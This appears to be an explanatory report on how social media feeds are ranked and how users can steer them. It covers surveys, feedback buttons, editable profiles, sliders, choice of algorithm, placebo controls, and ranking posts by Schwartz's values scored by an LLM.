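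The wording of a question also affects how people answer. For example, people may answer differently when a survey asks about their own anger at a post than when it asks them to guess whether others would be angry. Several participants had found it hard to get anything but fours and fives on a five-point scale, so they could not use a question like "worth your time" to tell good items from excellent ones. YouTube addressed this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

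Questions about a whole platform are less useful for ranking than questions about single items, because most changes to a feed barely affect the answers. When Facebook rebuilt its ranking around what it called meaningful social interactions, the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Only the largest platforms have enough users to detect an effect that small.

Meta researchers later compared three survey questions directly. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues surveyed users of a video feed in 18 countries and tried to predict who would return the next day. They added each person's answer about one video to a baseline model that already used that person's past and present activity.

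| Answer added to the model | People surveyed | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| Does it match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| How likely are you to return for more like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning helped. The researchers trained a model to predict the answer and used its predictions to adjust the ranking. Videos got a bonus if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 0.76 and a penalty if it was below 0.38, and the rest kept their scores. Over 14 days, visits per user rose by 0.03%, reported content fell by 1.36%, and presses of "not interested" fell by 2.6%.

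Meta says that its interest survey improved retention on Reels. This can be consistent with the table, because a feed with more videos that match people's interests may bring them back even if one answer about one video may poorly predict whether a person returns the next day.

The bigger difficulty is deciding what a survey is for. People may expect to return to a feed they wish they could give up, so the most successful question in the table measures the company's goal at least as much as the user's. "Was this video worth your time?" comes closer to measuring users' considered judgement, but a company that chose its questions by how well they predict retention would drop it. When Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, however, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

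Operators can also pick a question to support a decision they have already made. Former employees claim that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. The company could then demote misinformation and cite opinions its users really held, even though users had not set the standard.

### Ranking Twitter by what users say they want

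These tests all added survey predictions to an existing formula. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, examined what a feed would look like if it followed people's answers alone. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

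Participants saw all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. For every tweet, they said what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They also judged whether political tweets expressed hostility towards the other side. Participants completed 1,730 surveys, some taking part more than once, according to the 2023 preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues.

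The table compares Twitter's algorithmic feed with the chronological one. It gives the differences in standard deviations, which measure how much chronological feeds varied from person to person.

| Measure | Difference in the algorithmic feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
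| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

The algorithm was slightly better than chronological order at choosing tweets that people wanted, but worse at choosing political tweets. Because the chronological feed contains only accounts that people chose to follow, their choice of accounts cannot explain the extra anger and hostility in the algorithmic feed. However, the algorithm also influences that choice, since people tend to follow accounts it has shown them.

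Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. Compared with the feed from Twitter's algorithm, it contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less hostility between the two political sides.

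Nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The feed was also less partisan, mainly because it included fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. Participants felt no better about the other side after reading this feed than after reading Twitter's selection. The feed gave people more of what they said they wanted, which partly meant hearing less from those they disagree with.

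The small pool may explain some of this. People might welcome polite tweets from the other side, but the twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, probably included few of them. Users could give only three answers, so many tweets tied, and a simple remedy may be to break ties in favour of tweets that aren't hostile to the other side. When the researchers tried this, it greatly reduced hostility without narrowing the feed, although they, not the users, chose the rule.

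Politics may also be a special case. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. People may favour their own race or religion on impulse, but favour their own party both on impulse and deliberately.

A real platform could not repeat this exactly, because the researchers used each person's actual answers and a platform would have to rely mostly on predictions, which are often poor. A platform would also have far more than twenty posts to choose from, which could improve the results. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also judged only a snapshot of their feeds, so the study doesn't show whether they would like the new feed after using it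 for a week.

### What a "not interested" button does

A survey reaches people the operator picked at random. A feedback button is always available, so it can record a complaint as soon as it arises, but only from people who press it. The operator can use a press to remove an item or author, to lower the scores of similar items for that person, or to train a model of what people in general dislike. Social Media Today reported that Meta's "Show Less" button on Reels temporarily lowers the ranking score.

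Lowering a story's score may not change what the user sees. Suppose the reader who wants council news presses "not interested" on a celebrity story, and the operator subtracts 0.20 from the score of every similar story. With the original click-and-share scores, the next celebrity story drops from 0.40 to 0.20, which still puts it ahead of national politics at 0.17 and the council at 0.13. The reader has good reason to think the button is broken, even though it worked as designed, because a celebrity story still ranks first.

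The system also has to infer why the reader pressed the button. The reader may dislike celebrity news, this celebrity or the outlet, or may have already read the story. A button that names its target, such as "don't recommend this channel", is less ambiguous but covers fewer cases.

In 2022 the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation published *Does This Button Work?*, a test of four such controls on YouTube. The researchers analyzed data from 22,722 volunteers and surveyed more than 2,700 people. Engadget reported that "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%.

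People told the researchers that the controls changed nothing, and Mozilla concluded that "they're right". Its own figures show some effect, with 43% of unwanted videos stopped, but a person who still gets the other 57% may not notice. Some participants resorted to watching videos while logged out or through a VPN, which hides a user's location, to keep their recommendations clean. The figures describe YouTube in 2022, so they don't show how well its current buttons work.

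Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that, apart from following accounts, at most a few percent of their users used controls of this kind. Low use doesn't necessarily mean that the rest are content. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did, but when it hid the counts by default and let people restore them, 35% left them hidden. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find and reminding people about them.

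Feedback buttons can help an operator even when people rarely press them. In 2022, Facebook trained a model to predict when people would dismiss a post with the small "X" in its corner, and used the predictions in ranking. People's ratings of whether posts were worth their time improved by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%. Pressing a feedback button may therefore improve other people's feeds more than the user's own, much like marking an email as spam.

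When one user's feedback affects what others see, people can also abuse it by reporting or blocking posts to reduce an opponent's reach, sometimes in organised groups. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms have responded by capping how much such signals count, and have explored giving each user a trust score. Random surveys are harder to manipulate because people can't volunteer to answer them.

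### When the feed changes the answer

Surveys and buttons record what people want now, after months or years of using the feed. A reader who has seen celebrity stories every day for a year may have come to enjoy them, and may sincerely say they are worth the time. An operator that trains its model on such answers will count its own influence as success. It could also raise its survey scores by steering people towards tastes that are easy to satisfy.

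In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues propose a way to limit how much recommenders change people's preferences. The operator first trains a model of how people's preferences respond to what they see, and uses it to predict how a new recommender would change them before anyone uses it. The operator then compares the predicted preferences with reference points it considers safe, such as the preferences a person started with or those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Finally, the operator trains the recommender with a penalty for moving people too far from these reference points.

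In the news app, suppose the model predicts that the reader's interest in celebrities would grow slightly with random stories and a lot with the new recommender. The penalty would apply to the difference between the two increases. In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty kept changes in users' interests significantly closer to the safe changes than recommenders trained without it.

The first reference point, a person's original tastes, is flawed because people learn to like new things. It would penalize a recommender for introducing a reader to council news. Random recommendations leave room for some change, but people don't normally choose their news at random, so it is unclear why the resulting tastes should count as their own. Someone still has to decide which changes are acceptable, because the method doesn't specify them. The method also depends on a model of preferences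 that nobody can check directly. Carroll and colleagues sensibly suggest testing whether the model predicts people's behaviour, but a model can predict clicks well and still be wrong about what people want.

It is uncertain how much feeds change people in practice. Cunningham and colleagues found that large changes to ranking usually moved broad measures such as well-being and political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. But those experiments were short and measured general attitudes, and a taste for celebrity news could grow without affecting well-being or polarisation.

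An operator can look for such changes by withholding a new feature from a random group of users for a year or more and asking them and the other users the same questions. If the two groups' answers diverge, the feature is the likely cause, but the comparison doesn't show whether the change was welcome. The periodic review that Stray and colleagues suggest could help with that, especially if it also reminded users what they had said they wanted when they signed up.

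## Sliders, editable profiles and choice of algorithm

With surveys and feedback buttons, the operator still decides what each answer means and how much it counts. Settings let users make some of those decisions themselves. A setting can change the recommender's input, process or output. The input is mainly the user profile, which is the system's record of a person's interests. The process is the algorithm and its weights, and the output is the finished list.

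| Place | What the reader who wants council news could do | What the system recomputes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Add "local council" to the profile and delete "celebrities" | Everything from retrieval onwards | The model still relies on older evidence that the profile doesn't show |
| Process | Switch algorithm, or give local stories more weight | The scores, and sometimes the pool of candidates | The reader can't tell what a weight or an algorithm will do |
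| Output | Hide celebrity stories, or sort the rest by place | Only the contents and order of the list | The list contains no council stories to move up |

Output controls are quick because the app can hide a story without making new predictions, and they are easy to check because the reader sees the story disappear. They also change the recommendations the least. An edit to the profile can bring in stories that retrieval would have missed, but the reader can't be sure that the edit brought them in.

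### Editing the profile

Meta's "Your Algorithm" is a simple editable profile that lets people customise their feeds by opting in or out of topics (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*).

Many recommenders store a person's interests as a long row of numbers that a model has learned from clicks. Nobody can read or edit such a row, so the designer has to provide something readable, such as a list of topics, either in place of the numbers or on top of them. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) describe research by Balog and colleagues, who let users see and adjust the recommender's whole model of them instead of influencing it one item at a time. Later researchers have explored profiles written in ordinary sentences.

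In the news app, such a profile might read: "You follow planning and schools in your town. You often open celebrity stories." The reader could delete the second sentence and add "but skip routine planning notices" to the first, a condition that topic boxes can't express. The system then has to turn the text into scores. It can extract topics from the text, or give the text and each story to a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, and ask how well they match. Either method may misinterpret what the reader wants.

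Two sentences also leave out most of the information in years of clicks, so a recommender that used only those sentences would probably be worse at predicting which stories the reader opens. If the operator also keeps using the hidden numbers, the predictions improve but the reader's edits have less effect.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2022) found in *User-controllable Recommendation Against Filter Bubbles* that editing a profile can have little effect on recommendations. Using data from a video service, they switched each user's recorded gender and left the rest of the model unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, the separation between recommendations for men and women fell only from 0.116 to 0.115. The model had also learned a set of numbers for each user's ID, which still reflected the user's old tastes. When the researchers reduced the influence of the ID as well, the separation fell to 0.098.

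A deleted interest can also return if the system infers it again, for example when a reader removes "celebrities" and then opens one celebrity story. Designers can prevent this by storing what readers state separately from what the system infers, and giving readers' statements priority when the two conflict.

### Explaining a recommendation

Explaining a recommendation can help people find the part of their profile that needs editing. The news app might tell the reader that a celebrity story came first because they had opened eleven others like it that month, much as Amazon told its customers why it recommended a product.

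A reader who knows the cause still can't tell what removing it would do, so the app has to recalculate the list without the eleven clicks. Suppose the predicted chance of a click on the celebrity story then falls from 0.30 to 0.05, while the predicted chance of a share stays at 0.02. With a weight of 5 on shares, the story's score drops from 0.40 to 0.15, which puts it behind the national politics story (0.17) but still ahead of the council story (0.13). The reader learns that deleting the history won't put council news first, and can try something else before losing it.

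These forecasts take more work than explanations of the past because the app has to recompute the list for every change it describes. If the model was trained on the deleted clicks, an exact forecast would require retraining it without them. Leaving the clicks out of the reader's history when predicting takes much less computation, but gives only an estimate.

An explanation can also be plausible but wrong, especially if a separate program writes it after the ranking is done. Goyal and colleagues avoid this in their system by having the same calculation produce both the feed and the record that its explanations draw on.

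### Four commands against filter bubbles

Wang and colleagues say a person is in a "filter bubble" when a recommender keeps offering them the same kind of item because of who they are or what they clicked on before. Operators usually respond by adding variety to everyone's list, which can fill it with things people don't want. Wang and colleagues would instead tell each person how narrow their recommendations have become, for example on a scale from 1 to 5, and let them choose whether to respond with one of four commands.

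| | With a target | Without a target |
|---|---|---|
| About the user | More items that another group likes, such as teenagers | Fewer items tied to my own group, such as people my age |
| About the items | More of one category, such as romance films | Less of the category that dominates my history |

The commands without a target are for people who are tired of what they get but don't know what they would like instead.

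The system carries out a command without retraining. It starts by discounting the person's old tastes:

adjusted(u,i) = (1 − α) f(u,i) + α f(û,i)

Here f(u,i) is the usual prediction that user u will like item i. The term f(û,i) is the prediction without the numbers learned for that user's ID, so it rests on general features such as age. The strength of the discount, α, runs from 0 to 1. For a command about the user, the system also replaces or drops the feature in question. For a command about items, it adds a bonus:

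final(u,i) = adjusted(u,i) + β r(i)

When the person names a category, r(i) is 2 for items in it and 1 for all others. When the person only wants less of their dominant category, r(i) is 0 for items in that category and 1 for all others. The size of the bonus depends on β.

Suppose the reader's history is mostly celebrity stories, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. The first two columns of figures are invented, and the others follow from the formulas.

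| Story | Usual prediction | Without the ID | Adjusted | "More council stories" | "Less of my main category" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| National politics | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.470 | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| Local council | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.435 | 0.635 | 0.535 |

When the reader asks for council stories, the council story ranks first. If the reader instead asks for less of the main category, national politics ranks first and celebrities last, which may not be what this reader had in mind. Without the discount, the celebrity story would score 0.70 after the bonus and still rank above the council story, at 0.65.

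Wang and colleagues tested the commands only on old data. They picked people whose favourite category had changed between the earlier and later parts of their history, and treated the change as if those people had asked for it. One test used film ratings from 3,806 such people. With an ordinary model, the old favourite category took up 60% of the top ten. That share fell to 25% when the system was told to show less of the category and guessed what each person might prefer instead. Of the films people later liked, 7.7% appeared in the top ten after the command, up from 6.6%.

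The bonus alone produced most of that gain. Without the discount or the guess, the proportion of liked films still reached 7.6%, and the old category's share fell further, to 10%. An operator could reasonably start with just the bonus.

The command to show more of a named category looked far more accurate, finding 21% of the films people later liked. But the researchers took each person's target category from the data the system was meant to predict, which gave it part of the answer in advance. The command also filled the whole list with that category. In a similar test with books, the average top ten went from three categories to one, so the command replaced one filter bubble with another. A smaller β or a limit on how much of the list one category can take would reduce this narrowing.

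### Choosing between algorithms

People can also replace a recommender instead of adjusting it. In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (2015), Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues let users switch between four algorithms on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. One relied on average ratings and was barely personalised. Another used groups of films that people had picked when they joined. A third looked for films similar to those the user had rated highly. The fourth used matrix factorisation, which describes each person and film with a short list of learned numbers and looks for lists that match.

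About a quarter of some 3,000 users tried the switch. Most changed algorithm only a few times before settling on one. Matrix factorisation was the most common final choice, closely followed by the algorithm that looked for similar films. Far fewer people chose average ratings. The algorithms produced measurably different lists, but those differences did not directly predict which algorithm a person would choose.

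A quarter of users is a lot compared with the few percent who use a typical control on large platforms. But MovieLens attracts people who enjoy rating films, so its users may be unusually willing to experiment. The other three quarters, who saw only the operator's default algorithm, may have been content with it or may never have noticed the switch.

No default feed will please everyone. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, while the heaviest social media users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%.

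The social network Bluesky takes choice much further by letting anyone publish a feed algorithm for others to use. It has thousands of feeds, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*, but few independent developers can match the personalised recommendations of a big platform. Collecting and indexing every post on the network costs thousands of dollars a month. A reader who wants council news may therefore find a feed of posts containing the word "council", but not one that learns which council stories are worth reading.

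### MySky

Jonathan Stray of UC Berkeley and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University have built a Bluesky feed with a modern recommender and a panel for adjusting it. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, present the controls in the order in which the system uses them. Their screenshots give these values:

| Stage | Control | Value |
|---|---|---|
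| Sources | How far back to look | 7 days |
| | Accounts the user follows | 30% |
| | Posts that those accounts liked | 20% |
| | Authors and topics the user has liked | 25% |
| | Popular posts | 25% |
| Ranking | Engaging | 0.50 |
| | Constructive | 0.50 |
| | Politics | 1.0 |
| Diversification | Penalties for repeated authors and repeated topics | |

Raising one of the four percentages lowers the others. The percentages change which posts enter the pool, so MySky's users can influence retrieval as well as ranking. The diversity penalties apply last, to stop one author or one exhausting news story from dominating the feed.

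"Engaging" is the predicted chance that the user will like, share or comment on a post. "Constructive" is a score that rises when a post shows reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion or respect, and falls when it shows scapegoating, sweeping generalisations, moral outrage or toxicity, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026). An angry post can still count as constructive. The score builds on classifiers from Perspective API, whose toxicity ratings ordinary people audited with IndieLabel, so it may share some of the faults they found.

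Suppose an angry joke scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.3 for constructiveness, and a careful argument scores 0.4 and 0.6. If MySky adds the weighted scores, the joke ranks first at the default weights of 0.5 each, with 0.55 to the argument's 0.50. If the user moves "constructive" up to 0.7 and "engaging" down to 0.3, the argument ranks first, with 0.54 to the joke's 0.45. A panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows where each post came from and how much each part of the ranking contributed, so the user can check that the slider made the difference.

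The sliders work better for someone who wants a calmer feed than for someone who wants council news, because politics is the only subject they let users adjust directly. Someone who wants council news could raise the share of posts from authors and topics they have liked, but would first have to like some council posts, so they would still have the problem of teaching the system through behaviour.

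Stray (2026) reports in *GreenEarth is now MySky* that MySky had more than 60,000 daily users by late August 2026. That is far more people than in any laboratory study, but the figure includes everyone who reads the feed, whether or not they adjust it. MySky's makers do not seem to have published how many users move a slider. If the share were similar to MovieLens's, about 15,000 people would have tried one, but if it were closer to that of the large platforms, a few thousand at most would have. Either way, the default, which gives engagement and constructiveness equal weight, probably affects more people than any choice users make.

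Commercial platforms are adding controls too. In October 2026, the publishing platform Substack introduced controls that let readers ask for more or less video, prioritize long articles and mute keywords, as described in its *You told us you wanted more control over your feed* (2026).

### Pilot: checking and repairing a feed

Pilot, a system Goyal and colleagues built for Bluesky, works mostly on the output of other feeds. It gathers posts from accounts and feeds the user selects, then filters and reorders them by the user's rules. The researchers first watched seven people build feeds with it for about an hour each.

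These people used filters for things they were certain about and weights for matters of degree. One liked filters because their effect is "binary". Another avoided them for fear of missing something and used weights almost entirely. People added most exclusions by clicking on an unwanted word or author in a post. They found it hardest to think of words that expressed what they wanted. One person wanted to see less politics but couldn't think of keywords that covered it, so they settled for lowering the priority of certain authors.

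Goyal and colleagues then added features to deal with such problems, in three versions that each included everything in the previous one. Ten people tried all three versions in a single session, with the same prepared sources and ranking method. The table shows how many agreed with each statement.

| | Simple | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it adds | Choice of sources, preference buttons on each post | Filters, written requests, an editable list of stored preferences | Matching by topic, weights, explanations, the effect of each rule, undo history |
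| I trust how it interprets me | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| I can predict what a change will do | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| The controls interfere with reading | 1 | 3 | 5 |

More controls got in the way of reading, but trust did not steadily rise or fall with the number of controls. The middle version did worst because it showed people its stored rules but not what they did. In the full version, one participant noticed that a filter matched no posts, and said that without that information "you just start piling on filters".

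The buttons in the simple version recorded what people thought of a post but not why. One person pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system treated this as a dislike of art and design. In the full version, people could click on a topic inside a post to say which part they meant. Someone who wanted more podcasts and less Elon Musk could judge the two separately, even when both appeared in the same post.

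Mistakes also became easier to fix. One participant excluded a dietary term by keyword and emptied the feed, because the filter removed every post that mentioned the word. Switching the rule to match by topic restored the feed. Others deleted a mistaken preference or returned to an earlier state. Four of the ten participants found a version with fewer controls more demanding than one with more, mainly because correcting mistakes took more work.

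People may give up quickly when their attempts to correct their recommendations fail. One participant accidentally pressed "rarely show" on the wrong post, saw the unwanted post return, and said they would stop trying after about two more such failures. The system had followed the participant's instruction. A short message naming the post they had just marked might have preserved their trust.

Most problems became visible in the feed itself, usually because a setting had too strong an effect. A person who asked for a few more food posts got almost nothing else. Six participants wanted more variety, but they could not request it through Pilot's rules, which apply to single posts rather than the overall mix. Diversity penalties like MySky's would meet part of that need.

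Seven participants expected to use the buttons all the time and open the list of stored preferences only every week or two. One expected to open it mostly to undo the effects of hasty button presses. Goyal and colleagues call this accumulated work "preference debt". An app could reduce it by letting rules expire, or by asking users now and then whether an old one still applies.

The study can't establish how much control the public wants. It had only ten participants, mostly from science and engineering, who tried each version for a few minutes and guessed how they would use it later. Their preferences are also hard to interpret because the order of the versions may have influenced them. Everyone began with the simple version, then half tried the middle version before the full one and half did the reverse. In both groups, most people preferred the version they tried second. The reasons people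 gave for their difficulties are stronger evidence than their preferences, since many could point to the moment when something went wrong.

### Settings that do nothing

People may like a setting even if it has no useful effect. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) tested controls for a social media feed in an interview study and an online study. One slider appeared to adjust how popular the posts would be but actually put the feed in random order. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the results did not match their expectations, they often blamed themselves.

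That makes a broken control hard to detect. Users who think they misused a slider have no reason to complain, and the operator gets good results from its satisfaction survey.

A later, larger experiment found a much weaker placebo effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues had 762 American adults from a random sample of households browse a Twitter feed with a working slider, a fake slider or no slider. The fake slider raised satisfaction only slightly, and a follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

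The team also tested four explanations. People might expect a better feed and so perceive one. They might enjoy clicking a control and seeing it respond. They might value having a control even if they never touch it. Or a random order might really be better than a chronological one, because it brings up more surprising posts. Only people who used the slider became more satisfied, which fits the first explanation, and the predictions of the other three failed. But people chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

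Research outside social media also suggests caution about strong placebo effects. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people on choices between identical options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it improved their chances. The experiments measured how people judged their chances rather than how satisfied they were with a feed, so the results don't directly contradict Vaccaro and colleagues.

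Even a small placebo effect can mislead a designer, because the effect of a real control may be small too. Suppose people rate their feed 3.0 out of 5 with no slider, 3.2 with a fake one and 3.5 with a working one. Without testing the fake slider, the designer would attribute the whole gain of 0.5 to changes in the feed, when only 0.3 came from them. Researchers who use a fake slider should get participants' consent beforehand to possibly being misled, and tell them the truth afterwards.

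A designer can learn a lot about a setting without deceiving anyone, first by measuring how much the list changes when the setting is turned on or off. If moving a slider all the way across replaces one story in twenty, few readers will notice. The designer can also show people both lists without labels and ask which better fits what they asked for. If they choose no better than chance, the setting isn't working for them, even if they like having it.

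In daily use, people are best protected when they can check what a setting did. Hsu and colleagues note that settings such as "See fewer posts like this" often have effects that are vague, delayed or impossible to verify. A news app could instead show readers that a filter hid twelve celebrity stories this week and let them see which ones.

Hsu and colleagues consider fake controls on social media rarely ethical, partly because many people get their news there and need to know how an app selects it. One exception they allow is when someone with an eating disorder keeps asking for more dieting videos. A platform might quietly ignore the request, on the grounds that the person would approve of the plan if asked. But it could also refuse openly and explain why, which would protect the person without giving them a reason to distrust its controls.

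## Ranking a feed by values the user chooses

Most feed settings deal with topics, authors or formats. According to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), most current tools remove harmful content from the platform's feed, while newer ones such as Skyfeed and Graze let Bluesky users build feeds from topics, keywords, emotional signals and authors. These options suit a reader who wants council news better than one who wants more kindness and less boasting on any subject.

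*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes controls that let users rank their feeds by values they choose. An LLM scores how strongly each post expresses 19 basic values, the user sets how much of each they want to see, and a formula combines the two. In earlier experiments, researchers picked a value for everyone.

### Schwartz's circle of values

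The 19 values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who set out in 1992 to find a set of values that every society recognises. He defined a basic value as a goal that applies across situations and guides a person's life. His first list had ten. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided these into 19 narrower values and tested the new list on 6,059 people in 10 countries. The finer divisions can matter. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about the stability of society were more likely to think immigration had bad consequences, but caring about their own safety made no difference.

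Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motivation and overlap, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, taking a promotion that leaves less time for friends puts achievement ahead of caring. *Schwartz Value Theory* reduces the circle to two main conflicts: self-enhancement versus self-transcendence, and openness to change versus conservation. The table uses the simpler names that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed to users.

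| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Caring, responsibility, equality, tolerance, connection to nature | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth, reputation | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Independent thoughts, independent actions, novelty, pleasure | Conservation |
| Conservation | Tradition, lawfulness, respect, humility, personal security, societal security | Openness to change |

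A few values sit on a border. Humility, for instance, belongs partly to self-transcendence.

### From weights to a ranking

The LLM, GPT-4o, receives the text of a post with its images and links, the definitions of the 19 values and two examples that the researchers scored by hand. For each value it returns a whole number from 0, if the post doesn't support the value at all, to 6, if it supports it strongly. The user sets a weight for each value between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). The post's score is then:

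score(u,i) = Σₖ wᵤₖ vᵢₖ

Here wᵤₖ is the weight that user u gives to value k, and vᵢₖ is how strongly post i expresses that value. This sum is a dot product. The system sorts posts from highest score to lowest and keeps tied posts in the platform's order.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues imagine a user named Jeanne who wants posts about helping others and another named Jeff who wants posts about getting ahead. Suppose someone writes a post congratulating a neighbour on winning an award for running the town's food bank, and the LLM finds four values in it.

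| Value | Score | Jeanne's weight | Jeanne's total | Jeff's weight | Jeff's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 5 | 1 | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| Responsibility | 4 | 1 | 4 | −1 | −4 |
| Achievement | 3 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| Reputation | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| All values | | | 4 | | −4 |

A post that expresses none of these values scores 0, so it appears below the food bank post for Jeanne and above it for Jeff. If all their weights are opposite, they see the same posts in reverse order, apart from ties. Jeanne might decide that she does like hearing about her friends' successes and raise her weight on achievement to 0.5, which would increase the food bank post's score from 4 to 8.5.

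Because the formula adds up the scores for each value, it favours posts that touch on many values at once. A post that scores 2 on each of five values Jeanne likes gets 10 points, while a post entirely about caring gets 6. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that all 19 values became more prominent, on average, in the feeds people made.

The formula also doesn't use the circle. Someone can set both tradition and novelty to 1, and the system won't warn them that these values tend to conflict. The circle mainly helps show that the list covers the whole range of human values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report that people tended to choose weights that fit the circle, but the correlation was weak, with a magnitude of 0.15.

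### How well the labels match people's

The ranking depends on the LLM's scores, which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared with human ratings of about 4,500 posts, each rated by at least four people. The LLM's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on a scale from 0 to 6, while a typical rater differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The LLM did worse than a typical rater on only three values: novelty, achievement and personal security.

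Beating a typical rater is a low bar, because people disagree a great deal about which values a post expresses. The ratings come from *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,079 Americans rated 5,211 posts from X. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" thought it strongly expressed equality and had nothing to do with tradition, but they disagreed on whether it expressed humility.

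Epstein and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which compares how two raters order the 19 values from most to least expressed in the same post. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as it comes | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
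| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

By this measure, the standard model agrees with a person less than two people agree with each other. This is consistent with the earlier result, because scores can be close to the average on every value and still put the values in the wrong order. The correlations are low partly because most posts express few values, so a small change in one score can move a value many places in the ranking. Comparing the rows is more informative than looking at each correlation on its own.

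To adjust the model to each person, the researchers asked them 25 questions about how strongly particular posts express particular values. This helps partly because people seem to see their own values in what they read. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly a person held the value predicted how they rated posts for it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did not make this adjustment, so Jeanne's feed would be ranked by an approximation of what most people call caring, which may differ from her own idea of it.

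### Picking out a feed ranked by one value

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by a value, which they could not do if the scores were mostly noise. The 141 participants, all American users of X, installed a browser extension that collected posts from their own For You feeds. They also answered a standard 57-item questionnaire measuring how much they prioritised each of Schwartz's values. They then saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts side by side, one ordered by X's algorithm and the other by a single value that the participant held strongly. Participants chose the feed they thought contained more content reflecting that value. Each person did this four times, with a different value each time, for a total of 564 trials.

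Participants picked the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Fifty-two people picked it in all four of their trials, compared with about nine expected from guessing. If people always either saw the difference or guessed at random, they saw it in about 52% of trials. How often they picked the value-ranked feed varied widely from one value to another.

| Value | Trials | Picked out |
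|---|---|---|
| Power | 4 | 100.0% |
| Lawfulness | 16 | 93.8% |
| Connection to nature | 10 | 90.0% |
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% |
| Equality | 55 | 89.1% |
| Achievement | 30 | 86.7% |
| Tradition | 17 | 82.4% |
| Societal security | 45 | 75.6% |
| Independent thoughts | 84 | 72.6% |
| Pleasure | 39 | 69.2% |
| Novelty | 18 | 66.7% |
| Independent actions | 71 | 62.0% |
| Respect | 17 | 47.1% |

Some of these figures come from very few trials, and the rates for novelty, respect and wealth (62.5% of eight trials) are not clearly better than chance. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that some values are harder to grasp. Another possible reason is that X's algorithm already favours posts about novelty and independence, so ranking by those values changes less.

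Independent thoughts and independent actions came up most often, because so many participants held them strongly. The method was therefore weaker than average on two values that matter to many potential users. It did much better on caring, even though that is one of the values people disagree about most when rating single posts. Perhaps the disagreements matter less across a feed of 20 posts, where a reader needs only a general impression.

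### Adjusting several values at once

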